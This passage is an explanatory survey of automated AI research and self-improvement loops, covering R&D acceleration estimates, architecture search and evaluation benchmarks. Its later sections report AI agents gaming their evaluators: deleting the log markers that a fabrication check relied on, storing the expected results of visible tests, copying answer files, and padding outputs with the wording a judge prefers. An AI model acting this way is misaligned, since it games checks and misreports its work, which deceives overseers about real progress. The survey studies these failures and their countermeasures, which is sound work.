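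One family of selection tasks consisted of improving other agents' scaffolds, so if better task scores ever made for better improvers, they should have done so here. However, the main run also ended at 0.778. If these tasks leave little room above 0.78, two improvers of different skill could reach the same score, and speed would be the better measure. More runs would help, but every step requires fully evaluating a new agent, which the researchers considered too expensive.

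### Acceleration in a whole company

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examines whether Anthropic's models are speeding up the development of their successors. METR spent 11 weeks at the company, studied internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimates that Anthropic has been improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

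The main published measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of METR's assessment, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), this index has been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

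The ignition test changed the improver and kept everything else the same. METR compared two periods, between which Anthropic's staff, methods and computing power changed along with its models. It had no comparison group at Anthropic still working with the old models, so the 80% is a judgement rather than a measurement. People also still direct the work. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although researchers saw early signs of such contributions. But METR's assessment covers the development of some of the most capable models in the world, while Weco's experiment covers the scaffold of one agent.

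If AI did double the pace, it must have made researchers much more than twice as productive. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), by a METR employee who took no part in the assessment, explains why. Capability grows through more training compute, at rate c, and through better methods, at rate s. To double the total c + s while c stays the same, methods must improve at the rate c + 2s, which is 2 + c/s times the old rate. If compute contributed between half as much as methods and an equal amount, methods must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Improving methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power is unchanged, tripling the rate takes nine times the work. After allowing for uncertainty at the low end and for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra estimates a roughly tenfold increase in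 productivity. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold, but people are poor judges of their own productivity, and Cotra's calculation is sensitive to its assumptions.

Outsiders cannot check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the missing items. Cotra notes that the reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration are also missing. The published index gives some independent support for a speed-up, but readers have to rely on METR's judgement about AI's role in it. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence could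 be interpreted in several ways.

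## Searching for better architectures and training methods

Testing a new network architecture or training method takes far more compute than testing a new scaffold, because it requires a training run first. Systems that search for better designs therefore judge most candidates by an estimate that takes less compute, which can lead them to pick the wrong design.

### The three parts of an architecture search

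Researchers call the automated version of this work neural architecture search. It has three parts.

- **The search space** is the set of designs the system may consider. In one well-known small space, the network repeats a block with six connections, and each connection performs one of five operations, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 designs. For a system that writes its own code, the space is any program that runs.
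- **The search method** decides which designs to try. It can draw them at random, make small changes to the best designs so far, train a second network to propose them, or ask a language model.
- **The performance estimate** predicts how good a design would be after full training.

Estimating how well each candidate performs takes almost all of the computation in a search. In 2016, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google ran an early search that trained 12,800 image networks, tiny by current standards, using 800 graphics chips at a time.

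### Four ways to save on training

The simplest way to save computation is to stop training early. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that designs optimisers that contain a neural network. During the search, it trains each candidate for 5 epochs (passes through the training problems), and only the final choice gets 20. This favours designs that learn quickly, which may no longer be ahead after 20 epochs.

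Training a small model is another option, but it can favour designs that fix a problem only small models have, or miss designs that help only at larger sizes.

Systems can also share weights between designs. They train one large network that contains every design in the space as a sub-network, then score each design using the weights it inherits. In 2018, Hieu Pham and colleagues used this method to complete a search in less than a day on one graphics chip. But the shared weights are a compromise between thousands of designs, so the design that scores best with them may not be the one that would perform best if trained separately.

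Finally, a predictor can estimate a design's score without training that design. Some predictors learn from designs that have already been trained, and others apply a formula to the untrained network. Learned predictors are least reliable for designs unlike those they learned from. A search also tends to find designs that its predictor overrates, as Goodhart's law would suggest. Colin White and colleagues found in 2022 that the number of weights in a network was a predictor competitive with the formulas.

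### Kendall's tau

A cheap test doesn't have to predict the final score accurately, as long as it puts the designs in the right order. Kendall's tau measures how well it does this. Take every pair of designs, and let C be the number of pairs that the cheap test and full training put in the same order, and D the number they put in opposite orders. For n designs with no ties:

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

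Tau is 1 if the two orders match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Here is an example with four designs.

| Design | Accuracy in the cheap test | Accuracy after full training |
|---|---|---|
| A | 71% | 94% |
| B | 72% | 93% |
| C | 68% | 91% |
| D | 65% | 90% |

The quick test orders five of the six pairs correctly and reverses A and B, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Despite this fairly high τ, the search picks B, which is the wrong design. If the test had reversed C and D instead, τ would also be 0.67, but the search would have picked A, the best design. A test that put A first and reversed the order of the other three would have a τ of 0 and still find the best design. τ measures the whole ordering, while a search depends mostly on the order at the top. Fully training the top two designs would have corrected the mistake here with half the compute needed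 to train all four.

In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) had 16 AI agents propose designs for linear attention. Standard attention compares each word with all the earlier ones, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention keeps a memory of fixed size, so it needs much less computation for long texts. The team trained 63 candidates with 150 million weights each, then trained the winner, CFDN, and three human designs with 1.3 billion weights each.

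On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the four designs ranked in the same order at both sizes, so tau was 1. On common-sense questions, tau was −0.33, and the human design GDN2 went from first at the small size to last at the large one. Four designs are too few to say much about either test (a random order would match perfectly one time in 24), but a small model's common-sense score looks like a poor guide to the ranking at the larger size here.

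The search also used shortened versions of the tests. The table compares CFDN with GDN2, the design it started from.

| Test | Model size | GDN2 | CFDN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense, shortened | 150 million | 44.48% | 44.63% |
| Common sense, full | 150 million | 43.60% | 43.29% |
| Common sense, full | 1.3 billion | 52.65% | 54.53% |
| Retrieval, shortened | 150 million | 28.91% | 50.00% |
| Retrieval, full | 150 million | 25.79% | 29.76% |
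| Retrieval, full | 1.3 billion | 66.86% | 67.29% |

In the retrieval test, a model must find a fact hidden in a long text. CFDN's lead on this test shrank from 21 points to 4 when the model had to write out the answer, and to less than half a point at the larger size. Some shrinkage is normal for the best of 63 noisy scores. At 1.3 billion weights, CFDN still came first of the four designs in every category and used no more computation than the others. The search therefore found a better design, but its low-compute tests were a poor guide to where that design was better.

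The result of the search also depends on what the estimate measures. When Liu and colleagues repeated the search and scored candidates only on how well they predicted text, the winner had a much better LAMBADA score than CFDN but did worse on common sense and retrieval.

### When random search did just as well

By 2019, researchers had published many elaborate search methods, usually without checking whether a simple one would work as well. Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar tested this on two standard benchmarks, one for images and one for text, and found that random search with shared weights did about as well as the leading methods. In the same year, Kaicheng Yu and colleagues found that leading methods did no better on average than picking designs at random from the same space. They explained that people had already narrowed the spaces so much that most designs in them were good, and that rankings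 based on shared weights were too inaccurate to give the search much guidance.

Benchmarks built soon afterwards made such checks routine. For NAS-Bench-101, researchers at Google trained about 423,000 small image networks, three times each, and published the results. NAS-Bench-201 did the same for the space of 15,625 designs described above. Anyone can now run a search by looking up scores in a table, repeat it hundreds of times, and compute tau for any quick test. On NAS-Bench-101, evolution and some statistical methods beat random search by small margins. The earlier results are therefore better evidence of weak comparisons and bad estimates than of search being useless. But such tables are practical only for small networks, and nobody has one for the designs that language models now invent.

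### Searches run by language models

A language model can propose designs that no fixed list contains. It does not make them any cheaper to test.

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, by Shengran Hu, Cong Lu and Jeff Clune (2024), describes a system that searches for better scaffolds without training a model. A language model reads an archive of earlier agents and their scores, then writes a new agent as code. The new agent's score is its accuracy on a set of validation questions. The model reviews its own design before the test, but this review does not count towards the score. On separate test questions, the best agents beat hand-designed ones by 13.6 points in reading comprehension and 14.4 in maths. The researchers also moved agents developed with GPT-3.5 to stronger models, where the agents generally kept their advantage.

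Users of AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, supply the evaluator, a function that runs a candidate program and returns one or more numbers (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). Candidates can face a series of increasingly difficult tests, where only those that do well on the easier tests go on to the harder ones. Because AlphaEvolve needs relatively few candidates to make progress, it can spend around 100 hours of computing on testing each one. If the user asks for it, a language model can also grade qualities that are hard to measure, such as simplicity.

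AlphaEvolve's best-known results almost entirely avoid the problem of relying on low-compute estimates. The system found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous method, and anyone can verify this with algebra. It also sped up parts of Google's computing systems, including the training of the language model that AlphaEvolve runs on. If a new program computes the same thing as the old one, the evaluator only has to check that the outputs match and time the program at the size used in practice. A new architecture changes what the network learns, so it can't be checked this way.

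ASI-Arch does search for architectures, and a model's opinion makes up a third of its score. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, define the score as:

fitness = ⅓ × [σ(improvement in loss) + σ(improvement on benchmarks) + judge's mark]

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. The function σ flattens out as an improvement grows. The judge is a language model that marks novelty, elegance, complexity and efficiency from 1 to 10, and the system rescales the mark to between 0 and 1. Raising the mark from 5 to 8 adds 0.11 to the fitness.

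After about 900 candidates, further gains in loss and accuracy hardly changed the first two terms, so the judge's score counted for more. Xu and colleagues intended this, so that the search wouldn't optimize a single number. They cite the judge's rising marks as evidence that the designs kept getting more refined, but the marks would also rise if the designs were merely coming to fit the judge's preferences. The scale was also questionable from the start. The researchers told the judge to treat a human design called DeltaNet as a 5 and its successor, Gated DeltaNet, as a 10, but in their own tests at 1.3 billion weights, DeltaNet had the higher average accuracy, 51.04% against 50.46%. Most of that difference came from one benchmark, so it is weak evidence about which design is better, but the result doesn't support placing them five marks apart.

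The researchers did check the gains at larger sizes.

| Stage | Weights | Training text (tokens) | Designs tested | Designs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 20 million | 1 billion | 1,773 | 1,350 |
| First check | 340 million | 1 billion | About 150 | 105 |
| Final check | 1.3 billion | 15 billion | 5 | All 5 beat DeltaNet's overall average |

Nearly a third of the designs chosen for the first check failed it, so the check was worth doing. The five finalists beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.77 points on the benchmarks used during the search, but by only 0.29 on six new ones. More than half of the gain did not carry over, so Xu and colleagues are only partly right to conclude that the gains do not come from overfitting.

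The finalists also trained 18–32% more slowly than DeltaNet. DeltaNet could have trained on 21–48% more text in the same time, but the comparison used the same amount of text for all of them. Liu and colleagues handled this better by giving slower designs less training text.

Xu and colleagues counted a design as successful if it beat a fixed baseline. The number of successful designs grew steadily throughout the search, which they present as a sign that more computing reliably brings more discoveries. But with a constant success rate, this number would grow steadily even if later designs were no better than early ones.

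ASI-Arch discards any design whose loss is more than 10% below the baseline's, because the most likely explanation is that the network has access to the words it is supposed to predict. Other systems could usefully copy this rule. A separate check changes the later words in a text and confirms that the network's processing of the earlier words stays the same.

*ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up system that also searches for reinforcement learning algorithms and ways to select training data. The model's opinion is now an optional part of evaluating candidates. The best new reinforcement learning algorithms beat GRPO, a widely used algorithm, by up to 11.67 points on AIME 2024, or about three and a half of its 30 problems.

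### How often a proposed change helps

Published searches report the architectures and training methods that worked best. Benchmarks with hidden scoring also record failed attempts, which gives a better idea of how good current models are at finding improvements.

The newest benchmark is RSI Bench, from Scale Labs. In *Introducing RSI Bench*, Yi and Gosai (2026) tested 13 models on 45 tasks in AI research and development, such as choosing training data or designing an architecture. Each task starts with a working baseline, and the agent gets up to 12 hours on a high-end graphics chip to improve it. The score is the submission's improvement over the baseline on a hidden test, divided by the largest improvement possible. If the baseline solves 11% of problems and the submission solves 74%, the submission has gained 63 of a possible 89 points and scores 71%.

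GPT-6.2 Astra did best, closing 29.7% of the gap on average, and Claude Fable 5.2 closed 27.4%. On tasks about pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, no model averaged more than 6.2%.

Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement has not arrived. The low pre-training figure may understate the models' ability, because the best possible result can be set at a loss of zero, which no model can reach on ordinary text because it is never fully predictable. In a smaller rerun of ASI-Arch, the best of 120 attempts cut the baseline's training loss by 6.4%. On a scale that runs down to zero, that would close only 6.4% of the gap. The ranking of models and the trend are more informative than the distance from 100. GPT-6 Astra, released about a month before GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 24.9%.

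An average also doesn't show how often a change does harm. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports every result. Agents received ten research projects, each with its own training algorithm, and had four hours to improve the algorithm using a test that needed little compute. The benchmark then ran the edited code from scratch for up to 12 hours and scored the resulting model on a test the agent could not use. A score of 0.1 matches the original algorithm, and 1 is the best possible result.

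Of 290 attempts, 124 (43%) did worse than the original algorithm, including 19 that produced no usable model. More than half of the 124 scored between 0.095 and the original's 0.1, so many of them probably did little harm, and some may reflect only chance differences between training runs. The mean score across all attempts was 0.166. The best system, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250, which is 17% of the way from the original algorithm to the optimum.

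Some gains were very large. On one task, a model trained with the original reinforcement learning algorithm solved 17% of boards in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Several agents raised this to 100% by having a program work out the best moves and training the model to imitate them. This is sensible, but it only works for problems that a program can already solve, so it would not help much in training the next general model.

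Most submissions were less ambitious. Of the 263 whose changes Chi and colleagues could classify, 141 altered only settings such as training length or learning rate, and averaged 0.126. The 122 that changed how the model learns averaged 0.226, or 0.182 without the Sokoban task. Stronger systems tried such changes more often, so the difference isn't purely due to the changes themselves. Chi and colleagues also cite an experiment in which language models edited a small training program. The models mostly adjusted settings, which standard optimisation methods did better, a result similar to the random-search results of 2019.

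In *The Meta-Agent Challenge*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 or 24 hours to build another agent, which was then scored on hidden tests in maths, science or programming. Only 5 of 39 combinations of model and subject beat the human-built baseline's average score, one of them by just 0.2 percentage points. The baseline was an established agent for the two software subjects, but appears to have been a minimal agent with standard prompts for the other three, which makes the failures in those subjects more striking.

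Results also varied widely between runs. In three attempts, Claude Opus 4.6 built software-repair agents that solved 60%, 51% and 22% of the tasks, while the best human-built agent scored between 62% and 67%, so a single attempt is weak evidence about what a model can build. AIDE², which outscored the human-built agent it was compared with on the selection tasks, ran for eight days and could choose from 99 rewrites. The models in the challenge are several generations old. Opus 4.7, the next version, averaged 61% on the same software-repair tasks, against 44% for Opus 4.6, and on a set of command-line tasks it beat the best human-built agent by 39% to 33%.

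## Scores that rise while the intended ability does not

In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat of Stanford University built EURISKO, a program that wrote its own heuristics, or rules of thumb, and kept the ones that seemed useful. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes how the program stored every concept and rule as a record with named fields, including one for the item's creator and one, called Worth, for a number representing the item's value. The program adjusted these numbers with experience. In a war game about fleets of spaceships, it lowered the worth of energy guns from 500 to 100 after simulated battles showed that armour easily stopped them, according to Johnson's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984).

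During one run of Lenat's program, a new rule's worth score kept rising, although the rule did nothing useful. It found the concepts with the highest worth scores and entered its own name as their creator, so it got credit for other rules' discoveries. Lenat, who used to leave the program running overnight and read the results in the morning, noticed the rising score. The program could not have distinguished this rule from a valuable one, because it measured value by the same score that the rule had raised.

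A score can rise without the intended ability for three reasons:

- The evaluator is wrong. It gives high marks to bad results or low marks to good ones.
- The evaluator is incomplete. Its marks are correct, but it leaves out something that matters.
- The system can influence the evaluator, for example by changing the records that the evaluator reads.

EURISKO's rule and the collapse under majority voting are both examples of influence. In majority voting, the model that earns the reward also casts the votes. Each cause needs a different remedy. More tests can help if the evaluator is incomplete, but they do little good if the system can alter the results.

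### Removing the markers that a check relied on

Zhang and colleagues met the same problem when they used the Darwin Gödel Machine to fix a fault in its own agents. When given very long inputs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a command and its result as plain text without running the command. One log listed six tests as passed, though none had run. Sakana AI, one of the organisations behind the work, explains in its summary, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, that the false log then became part of the agent's input, so the agent carried on as if its code had passed.

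The researchers asked the system to stop its agents from making up tool use, and scored each version on three coding tasks. On each task, a version could earn up to one point for a log free of made-up tool use, and up to one more if the model used real tools in every call. The scaffold wrote special markers into the log whenever a tool ran, so markers in the model's own text meant it was imitating a tool call. The agents had instructions not to change the markers and could not see the checking code.

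After 150 iterations, one version averaged 1.67 out of 2 without cheating. Its edits improved the logging and tried remedies such as deleting invented results from the output, which does not stop the model from producing them. Another version scored a perfect 2.0 after only two edits because it had stopped writing the markers that the check looked for, so the model could go on inventing results undetected. A rule that kept the highest-scoring version would have chosen this one.

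The researchers discovered the trick by reading the code changes, which the archive records for every version. Their main precaution was to hide the checking code from the agents. They say that agents cheated more often when they could see it, but give no figures. Hiding it did not prevent this case because the agents could still edit the logging code that produced the evidence. Moving the logging to a part of the system that the agents could not edit would have prevented this method of cheating.

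### Code that is faster only in the test

An incomplete evaluator can give misleading scores without any tampering. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026), by researchers at Weco AI, measures how often this happens when agents optimize code. The agents edited a given program rather than themselves, but they proposed, scored and selected changes in the same loop that self-modifying systems use. They saw a public score at each step, and the researchers kept a second, more realistic test private.

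In 43 tasks, the agent had to speed up a GPU kernel. The public score was the kernel's speed when run alone, and the private score was its speed in training, as in Weco's test of AIDE². In the other 10 tasks, the agent had to improve an algorithm for problems such as scheduling or packing. The public score came from a few test cases and the private score from the full set. The researchers counted a result as reward hacking if the public score improved and the private one did not.

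By that definition, 73.8% of the kernel optimizations and 46.8% of the algorithmic ones were reward hacking. The problem grew with more steps. The share of kernel tasks with a public gain exceeded the share with a private gain by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 points after 100.

The definition of a hack is broad. A kernel may be faster but account for so little of the training time that the total barely changes, and measurement noise then determines whether it counts as a hack. The 73.8% is therefore better evidence of how often the public score was misleading than of how often an agent exploited it. A misleading score is a problem for a rule that has to accept or reject changes, whether or not an agent exploited it.

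The researchers tried a countermeasure called retrospection, in which the agent reviews its past edits and scores for signs that it is exploiting the test. Any warning goes into its later prompts. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reprints the study and gives the share of reward hacking under each schedule.

| When the agent reviewed its work | Kernels | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|
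| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After a random 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After a random 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After a random 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After every gain in the public score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviewing 15% of steps helped, but reviewing 10% or 20% did not. This has no obvious explanation, so some of the benefit may be luck. Reviewing every gain had the best result for kernels and the worst for algorithms. Choosing versions by their private scores may be more promising. AIDE² did this and reward hacking on kernels fell, though nobody established the cause.

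### Longer programs

In SpecBench, the later benchmark, agents write 30 complete programs, from a file parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combine features. For a database, a visible test might join two tables, while a hidden one might also group the rows and filter the groups. The hidden tests require nothing beyond the written specification, and a reference program passes both sets. SpecBench measures the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate.

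Every leading agent scored close to full marks on the visible tests, but the gap grew with program length. Its 90th percentile, the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code length. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. Weaker models had larger gaps, and more search did not reliably close them.

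Zhao and colleagues attribute the trend to the number of possible interactions between features, which grows much faster than the number of features. Thinner testing may also contribute, since the longest programs have about nine times as much code as the shortest but almost the same number of visible tests (54 on average, compared with 53). Program length explains only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

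The most extreme case involved a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a computer. One search produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It then found a fake that stored the expected results of the visible tests. The search selected the fake, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent wrote separate code for each feature, and the parts did not work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues call both kinds of gap "reward hacking", although they agree that the second is not deliberate. An ordinary unfinished program could also produce the second kind.

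The obvious countermeasure is to let the agent see tests that combine features. This cut the database's gap from 35 to 9 points, a drop equal to about three of its 11 hidden tests. But the compiler's gap rose by 25 points, and the gap hardly changed on several other tasks. Tests that combine features seem to help when the agent can do the work but lacks the feedback.

Human supervision did not remove the problem either. Zhao and colleagues tested a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under continuous supervision. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all the difference came from invalid programs that the compiler accepted but should have rejected. Its developers had relied on a respected collection of more than 900 test programs, which checks whether valid programs run correctly but not whether the compiler rejects invalid ones.

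### A robot that passed its tests but not its task

*What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026) followed a self-improvement loop for 123 rounds. Coding agents built on OpenAI models examined the failures of a simulated kitchen robot, wrote new skills such as grasping, and installed outside models for tasks such as recognising objects. People could not write robot code and could repair only the test system, which included the evaluators, acceptance tests, record of earlier attempts and description of the robot's motors.

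The target task was to put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge, which takes about 15 steps. A proposed change first had to fix a recorded failure in a replay. It was then tested against the old version in new scenes and on another task that the agent proposing the change never saw.

Over the whole run, 57 skill changes passed. The robot completed the fridge task in none of 486 attempts and a cabinet task in none of 256. It completed a sink task in 14 of 230 attempts, but earlier steps had failed in nine of those 14, and most of the successes were accidents in which the object fell into the sink. People made 113 repairs to the test system, about two for each accepted skill change.

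Wang concludes that a change helps only under three conditions:

- **Representability:** the description of the failure must identify its real cause.
- **Expressibility:** a fix must exist among the things that the agent can change.
- **Resolvability:** the test must be able to tell a better change from a worse one.

The loop's clearest success met all three. The condiments started out of the robot's view, but the evaluator first reported a different problem, and the agent worked on that instead. After people corrected the report, the agent requested a model for choosing viewpoints, fixed a bug in it and built a search skill. By round 16 the robot was searching for objects it could not see. Wang writes that these failures then disappeared, although the round-by-round record still lists some of them up to the last round.

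The first condition failed when the robot had to reach for things. The evaluator counted an object as reachable if it was within 0.85 metres of the base of the arm. The agent's skill came to park the robot with the object just inside that limit, and in 276 recorded successes the distance was between 0.849 and 0.850 metres. The grasps that followed could not reach the object. After round 37, people replaced the distance test with a check based on the arm's real controls and added a missing lift mechanism to the robot's description. The loop accepted its first approach skill in round 62 and its first grasping skill in round 63, but the fridge task still failed.

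The failure of expressibility arose in identifying the top shelf. The robot's recognition models could find shelves but not tell which was on top. The agent could write only code, so it added geometric rules until the skill had 3,056 lines and 33 adjustable thresholds. In 27 attempts on two recorded scenes, the rules always fixed one scene and never the other. A vision-language model, which interprets an image and a sentence together, identified the right shelves in all four views that Wang tried. The agent kept requesting repairs to the existing model until a person suggested using a vision-language model instead. It then installed several, but no skill ever called them, so they had no effect on the robot.

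The tests did not reliably tell the old and new versions apart, because some were too easy and others gave noisy results. Between rounds 40 and 65, 22 changes passed even though the new version neither won nor lost against the old one in any new scene. These changes had fixed only the replayed failures, which the agent had already seen. When people reran 36 comparisons in which the two versions had differed, 16 of the differences did not recur. People therefore required comparisons to be repeated. They also repaired the loop's memory, which had recorded untried requests as failures.

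After these repairs, only two changes passed in 21 rounds, so the tests were probably harder to pass by luck. But the robot completed one of its next 252 attempts across all three tasks, compared with 13 of 434 in the phase before.

A real improvement can also have almost no effect on a long task. Wang expresses the gain in overall success as a product, which in simplified notation is:

ΔS = π × Δp × c

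Here π is the chance that the robot reaches the step being changed, Δp is the improvement in that step, and c is the chance that all later steps succeed. From round 66 on, only 2.7% of fridge attempts passed the first four steps. Suppose a change raises success at the fifth step from 50% to 80%, and there is a 10% chance that all the remaining steps succeed. Then ΔS is 0.027 × 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.00081, which is one extra success in about 1,200 attempts. In round 118, a new grasping skill performed better in repeated comparisons in new scenes, including one on the held-out task, but the next 60 attempts produced no successes. Learning was also concentrated where evidence was plentiful, with 51 of the 57 accepted changes concerning perception, which comes first.

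Wang suggests starting some tests partway through the task, so that later steps get more practice, but did not try it. The experiment was a single run without controls, during which Wang changed the language model once and the reasoning effort setting twice. Wang's claim that the agent was rarely the bottleneck is therefore based on reading the records, not on a comparison with a stronger agent. ENPIRE, another robot system from 2026, offers some support for this claim. It has a dedicated module for resetting and checking each attempt, and Wang reports that its agents reached near-perfect success on difficult real-world manipulation tasks.

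### When a language model does the judging

A language model used as a judge adds another weakness, because the wording of an answer can change its score. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) lists eleven failures from months of running loops that rewrote prompts for contract analysis, legal compliance and code review. It groups them into biased judges, faulty scoring software, wrong labels and reward hacking.

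In one case, a judge compared an agent's explanations with those of human reviewers. The optimizer, a model that rewrites the agent's prompt, added an instruction to fill the explanations with the judge's preferred terms. The share of explanations the judge accepted rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in finding defects did not change. Wahi relies partly on held-out cases to detect this kind of overfitting, but they are unlikely to be enough here because the same judge would reward the same wording on new cases. Measuring separately whether the agent found the defects is a better check.

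In another case, faulty scoring software made a broken prompt look like an improvement. An optimizer was editing a judge's prompt to bring its marks for code closer to reference scores, and it replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge's output no longer contained any marks, so the software filled in 3 out of 5 for everything. Those default marks were closer to the reference scores than the original marks, with the average error falling from 0.96 to 0.92 points, and the loop accepted the broken prompt until a person noticed. Wahi's later system rejects any edit that breaks the prompt's format or changes the output it asks for.

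Wrong labels did more lasting damage. A bug in the software that imported human decisions labeled some illegal clauses as acceptable, so an agent lost points for correctly reporting missing tax clauses. The optimizer then deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt, which raised its score but made it worse at its job.

Some agents also had access to files that contained the expected answers from earlier runs. They reported 100% on six sets of cases. After Wahi removed the old files and the agents' access to files, scores on the same sets ranged from 35.3% to 88.9%. The largest set, with 47 cases, fell to 68.1%. The perfect score on that set had revealed the cheating because one case mistakenly required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation, which no honest analysis would do. Wahi now plants impossible cases on purpose, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation.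 This catches an agent that copies every answer but could miss one that copies selectively.

Improving the judge proved difficult. Wahi compared its marks with reference scores for 54 collections of code. Four rounds of rewriting the scoring guide never raised exact agreement above the original 46.3%. Making the judge write its reasons before its mark raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%, a gain of five exact matches over the previous round but only three over the start. Each figure comes from one run, and another model, adjusted to match human experts, supplied the reference scores for 39 of the 54 collections.

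Wahi's broader remedy is to let fixed checks override the judge. The optimizer can't apply its own edits, and an edit that passes both the fixed checks and a reviewing model must still hold up when the tests are rerun. In about 50 rounds, this system recorded 13 rejections or reversals. The reviewing model had approved six of these edits, which then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%, so the rerun was clearly useful. But the 13 appear to include the placeholder edit, which Wahi says a person caught, so the checks may have prevented somewhat fewer than 13 failures.

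The best evidence that the edits also produced real gains comes from a set of 100 cases. The pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 cases the optimizer could use and by 10.5 points on the 19 held-out ones. Wahi considers the similar rises unlikely to be a coincidence, but the held-out rise amounts to only two more passes, and rerunning an unchanged system could change the number of passes by one.

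## Changing the evaluator, or doing without a benchmark

If a system keeps improving itself, its strong candidates eventually all get about the same score on any fixed test, so the test is no longer useful for ranking them. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) searched for agents that write scientific papers and used a fixed AI reviewer to judge them. By the end, the reviewer accepted all 75 of the agent's test papers, so no later agent could have scored higher.

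Making the evaluator stricter as the system improves would solve this problem, but if the evaluator can change freely, scores may rise only because it has become more lenient, as happened with models that judged their own judgements. Something else has to stay fixed while the evaluator changes.

### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed that species evolve against each other rather than towards a fixed standard, an idea known as the Red Queen hypothesis. In Iacob and colleagues' system, agents and their evaluators improve together in a similar way. Each version in the archive contains agents that do tasks, evaluators that mark the work, and a meta agent that can edit all of this code. The search picks versions to edit and test by the Huxley-Gödel Machine's rule. The evaluators change as follows:

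1. The system freezes the current evaluator, which marks all work until the next checkpoint.
2. Meanwhile, the search produces new versions with evaluators of their own, called challengers. The system tests these on examples with known answers, such as papers that a conference accepted or rejected.
3. At the checkpoint, the evaluator with the best cautious estimate of accuracy on the known answers takes over. The incumbent wins ties.
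4. If a challenger wins, the system deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator.

The cautious estimate is the 5% quantile of the distribution Beta(1 + S, 1 + F), where S is the number of examples the evaluator got right and F the number it got wrong. An evaluator that is right on 9 of 10 examples gets an estimate of 64%, and one that is right on 80 of 100 gets 73%. The second ranks higher because 10 examples are too few to rule out luck.

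A challenger with 81 right answers out of 100 replaces an incumbent with 80, though one extra right answer is hardly evidence that it is better. This rule is weaker than the one Iacob and colleagues describe in a plain-language account of the system, where a challenger takes over only when they are fairly sure it is better. The system also reuses the same known answers at every checkpoint, so the best of many challengers may have scored highest by luck. Under the paper's own bound, if every estimate is within η of the evaluator's true accuracy, the replacement can still be up to 2η less accurate than the incumbent.

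The system has to discard the old reviewer's scores because they are on a different scale from the new reviewer's. Suppose a lenient reviewer accepted 8 of writer A's 10 papers, and its stricter replacement accepts 5 of writer B's 10. A combined ranking would put A first, even if the new reviewer would accept only 3 of A's papers. The system keeps the papers, so the new reviewer can score them if the search returns to A. It also keeps scores that never depended on the reviewer, such as whether a program passed its tests. In a control run that kept the old reviewer's scores, changing the reviewer hardly affected the ranking of agents (the rank correlation stayed at 0.90 or above), and reviewer replacements eventually stopped.

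Marking old work again takes a lot of computation, so the checkpoints get further apart, for example after 1, 2, 4 and 8 evaluations. Most of the main runs had 12,288 evaluations, which puts the last checkpoint at 8,192. Even if the system replaced the evaluator and marked everything again at every checkpoint, it would add only 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 8,192 = 16,383 markings. Allowing a replacement after every evaluation could require about 75 million. The longer gaps also give later evaluators, which should be better, more time to guide the search.

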